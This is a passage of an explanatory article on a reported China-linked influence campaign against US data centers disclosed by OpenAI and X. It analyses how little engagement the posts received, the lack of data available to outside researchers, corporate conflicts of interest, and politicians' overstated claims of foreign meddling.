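Zero engagement is a poor result even for a failed influence operation. DiResta describes six networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections and that Twitter's staff linked to China and Iran. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. At that rate, about 14 of Linvill's 90 posts would have had at least one like. Zero engagement also means that the operators' own accounts weren't liking or reposting one another's posts, although their plan for Facebook relied on that.

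Linvill slightly overstated his data when he said that "no real humans saw these posts". Engagement counts only people who react, and someone can read a post about electricity prices without reacting. Nimmo makes the same point in his paper about measuring opinion from comments. A few people may well have seen the posts, particularly anyone who searched for news about the auction, but there is no sign that they were affected.

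A single hashtag also can't capture the whole campaign, because OpenAI lists two others and the operators could have published posts with no hashtag. Even if all 59 accounts were among the 200 that X counted, they would make up only 30% of that group. A sample of suspended accounts probably also overrepresents those with few readers, because accounts that lasted longer had more time to find readers.

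Engagement is usually very uneven, so a sample of 90 posts could easily miss a rare successful one. Among the 2022 tweets, the most successful had 31,303 engagements, while the great majority had no likes. OpenAI's investigators, who started from the ChatGPT output rather than a hashtag, didn't report finding a successful post either. Because the two searches were prone to missing different posts, this makes it more likely that there wasn't one.

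### Why outsiders had so little to work with

Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a screenshot because X no longer gives researchers the data behind its announcements. Twitter used to share this data, and on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave outside researchers the posts from the six midterm networks. DiResta's group at Stanford and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis on 1 November, which found that the networks had mostly failed to reach anyone.

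Twitter had login patterns, device information and internet addresses that outsiders couldn't see. The researchers could follow an operation onto other platforms, and they sometimes disagreed with Twitter's account of it. In the 2022 case, they noticed that some of the Iranian accounts were also active on Reddit, where one of the networks had gained some attention.

DiResta says this cooperation collapsed within months, after congressional investigators and others portrayed it as censorship. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of such operations between 2019 and 2024 and then shut down. She is not neutral, since she lost her research program. But her complaint about X's announcement is easy to verify, since the post has no engagement figures or list of accounts.

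X could settle most of the open questions by publishing the 200 accounts' posts and view counts. It could also say when it suspended each account, which would show whether any lasted beyond January.

### Can companies that need data centers be trusted on this?

Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them, according to The Next Web. He recommended taking such research "with a pinch of salt". DiResta notes that OpenAI and X both have a stake in the subject. OpenAI and Musk's AI businesses both depend on data centers.

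OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaign on the most important points. It called the debate legitimate and the public's concerns "sincerely held", and it reported that the campaign had failed. Nimmo told reporters that there were reasonable people on both sides. These companies could benefit from exaggerating, because opposition to data centers looks less legitimate if China is behind it, but a company trying to blame its critics on China would have had good reason to leave those statements out.

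Linvill's search further weakens the objection on the basic facts, because it would now be hard to argue that OpenAI invented the campaign. Linvill doesn't build data centers, and he searched independently in an archive that neither company controls. He found posts there with the hashtag that OpenAI had reported.

A conflict of interest can still affect what a company publishes and how it presents its findings. OpenAI devoted half a report to an operation that hardly anyone noticed, and in that report called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". Woolley's advice is most useful for the attribution to a Chinese contractor, which nobody outside the company can check.

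The objection applies more strongly to X. X also called the debate legitimate, but it withheld the engagement figures, the evidence most likely to show that the accounts didn't matter. OpenAI at least said plainly that the campaign had failed.

Headlines can also leave out a report's careful wording. Axios titled its story on X's announcement "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage", but the article itself calls the opposition "very real" and says the two campaigns OpenAI reported failed to catch on. People who read only the headline would have come away with nearly the opposite of what OpenAI found.

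### How politicians and developers used the findings

The claim that China was behind opposition to data centers was already popular before OpenAI published anything. In May 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, faced protests against Stratos, a huge data center he was backing in Utah. He claimed to have found "two cells" working for the Chinese government, a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah and a political consultancy. Both denied it. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to the previous ten years, which doesn't fit O'Leary's claim of millions of dollars from the Communist Party.

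O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" for his statements (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*). The nonprofits he accused have sued him (Deseret News, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said on Fox Business that places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". Fortune (2026) found that neither man had offered concrete evidence.

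Industry groups made similar claims in the week before the report. They admitted they couldn't say exactly how many posts against data centers came from China, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, replied that she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country were asking her for help.

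In early June, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief lawmakers on foreign propaganda about data centers. His letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. As Axios describes it, that figure covers opposition campaigns in general and doesn't show how much of the opposition was foreign. Readers of a letter about foreign propaganda could easily mistake it for a measure of foreign opposition.

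OpenAI's report gave people already claiming foreign meddling a real case to point to. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted that it would "further fuel claims" by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling. The case was much narrower than those claims, because OpenAI had reported nothing about foreign money going to American groups.

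X's announcement gave a larger number. DiResta complained that politicians were already describing 200 accounts in a larger network as 200,000 accounts "manufacturing opposition to American data centers". That description overstates the size of the campaign a thousandfold and assumes that it succeeded in creating opposition.

The day after X's announcement, Fox News asked Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, whether China was driving the concerns about data centers. Abbott said that China was trying to influence the debate, but that he had restricted construction after listening to Texans, and that "none of that has anything to do with China". Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that "it's probably not a Chinese psyop" if Abbott and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, agree on something.

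### Effort and effect

DiResta's group at Stanford used to repeat that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". OpenAI and X showed that somebody in China probably made an effort to post about American electricity bills. To show that the posts had an effect, they would also need some evidence that real people saw them, and a reason to think that those people changed their minds or acted differently because of them.

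This gap is easy to miss when the numbers are large. Nimmo gives the example of the 126 million American Facebook users who could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content between 2015 and 2017. He writes that the figure shows the operation was big but can't be used to measure meaningful impact. X's figure of 200,000 accounts is even less informative, because it counts only the accounts the operators had, not the people who might have seen their posts.

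Alethea's research on foreign coverage of data centers has the same problem. The company found Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets and accounts discussing the subject, and warned that the activity could lead to stalled permits and "radicalized opposition" if nobody stopped it. When Richards asked about this, Alethea said its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". Richards also found that most of the examples reused accurate American journalism, often for readers outside the United States. Articles for those readers, such as a Reuters story about power bills republished in a Chinese-language newspaper, are unlikely to influence a county commission in Utah.

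Opposition to data centers also has many ordinary explanations. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) argues that an industry associated with billionaires, heavy power use and enormous buildings would have angered many Americans without any foreign help. Masley describes himself as pro-market and pro-growth, so he has no obvious reason to favor the protesters. He calls the effect of foreign influence so far "pretty negligible". The lack of engagement on the posts that Linvill and OpenAI traced fits that view, though neither examined every possible form of influence, such as quiet payments to activists or influencers. Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out such payments but saw no need for them, since the people complaining about data centers were real.

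### Why expose an operation that failed?

If almost nobody saw the posts, OpenAI and X could have banned the accounts without announcing it. DiResta thinks failed operations are still worth disrupting, because fake accounts become more credible the longer they last. The Data Center Bandwagon operators had written that they aimed to build their accounts' credibility over time.

An operation that fails at first can also improve. Nimmo writes in his paper that the Internet Research Agency had little success outside its own accounts in September 2014, but by late 2016 he considered it a Category Six. An investigator who had dismissed it in 2014 because nobody was reading its posts would have underestimated the threat. Most operations never improve that much, but it is hard to tell early on which ones will.

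Publishing the details, rather than just removing the accounts, lets other people look for the same operators elsewhere, which OpenAI gives as a reason for its report. Linvill needed only one hashtag from a screenshot, and he would have had no particular reason to search for it without the disclosure.

Nimmo warns that even hostile coverage can help an operation by introducing its content to a new audience. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by the time The Next Web wrote about it, and it included cartoons from accounts that had apparently reached almost no one on their own. Viewers knew that the accounts were suspected fakes, but X didn't tell them how few people had seen the posts before. They therefore couldn't know that the announcement had probably given the cartoons their largest audience.
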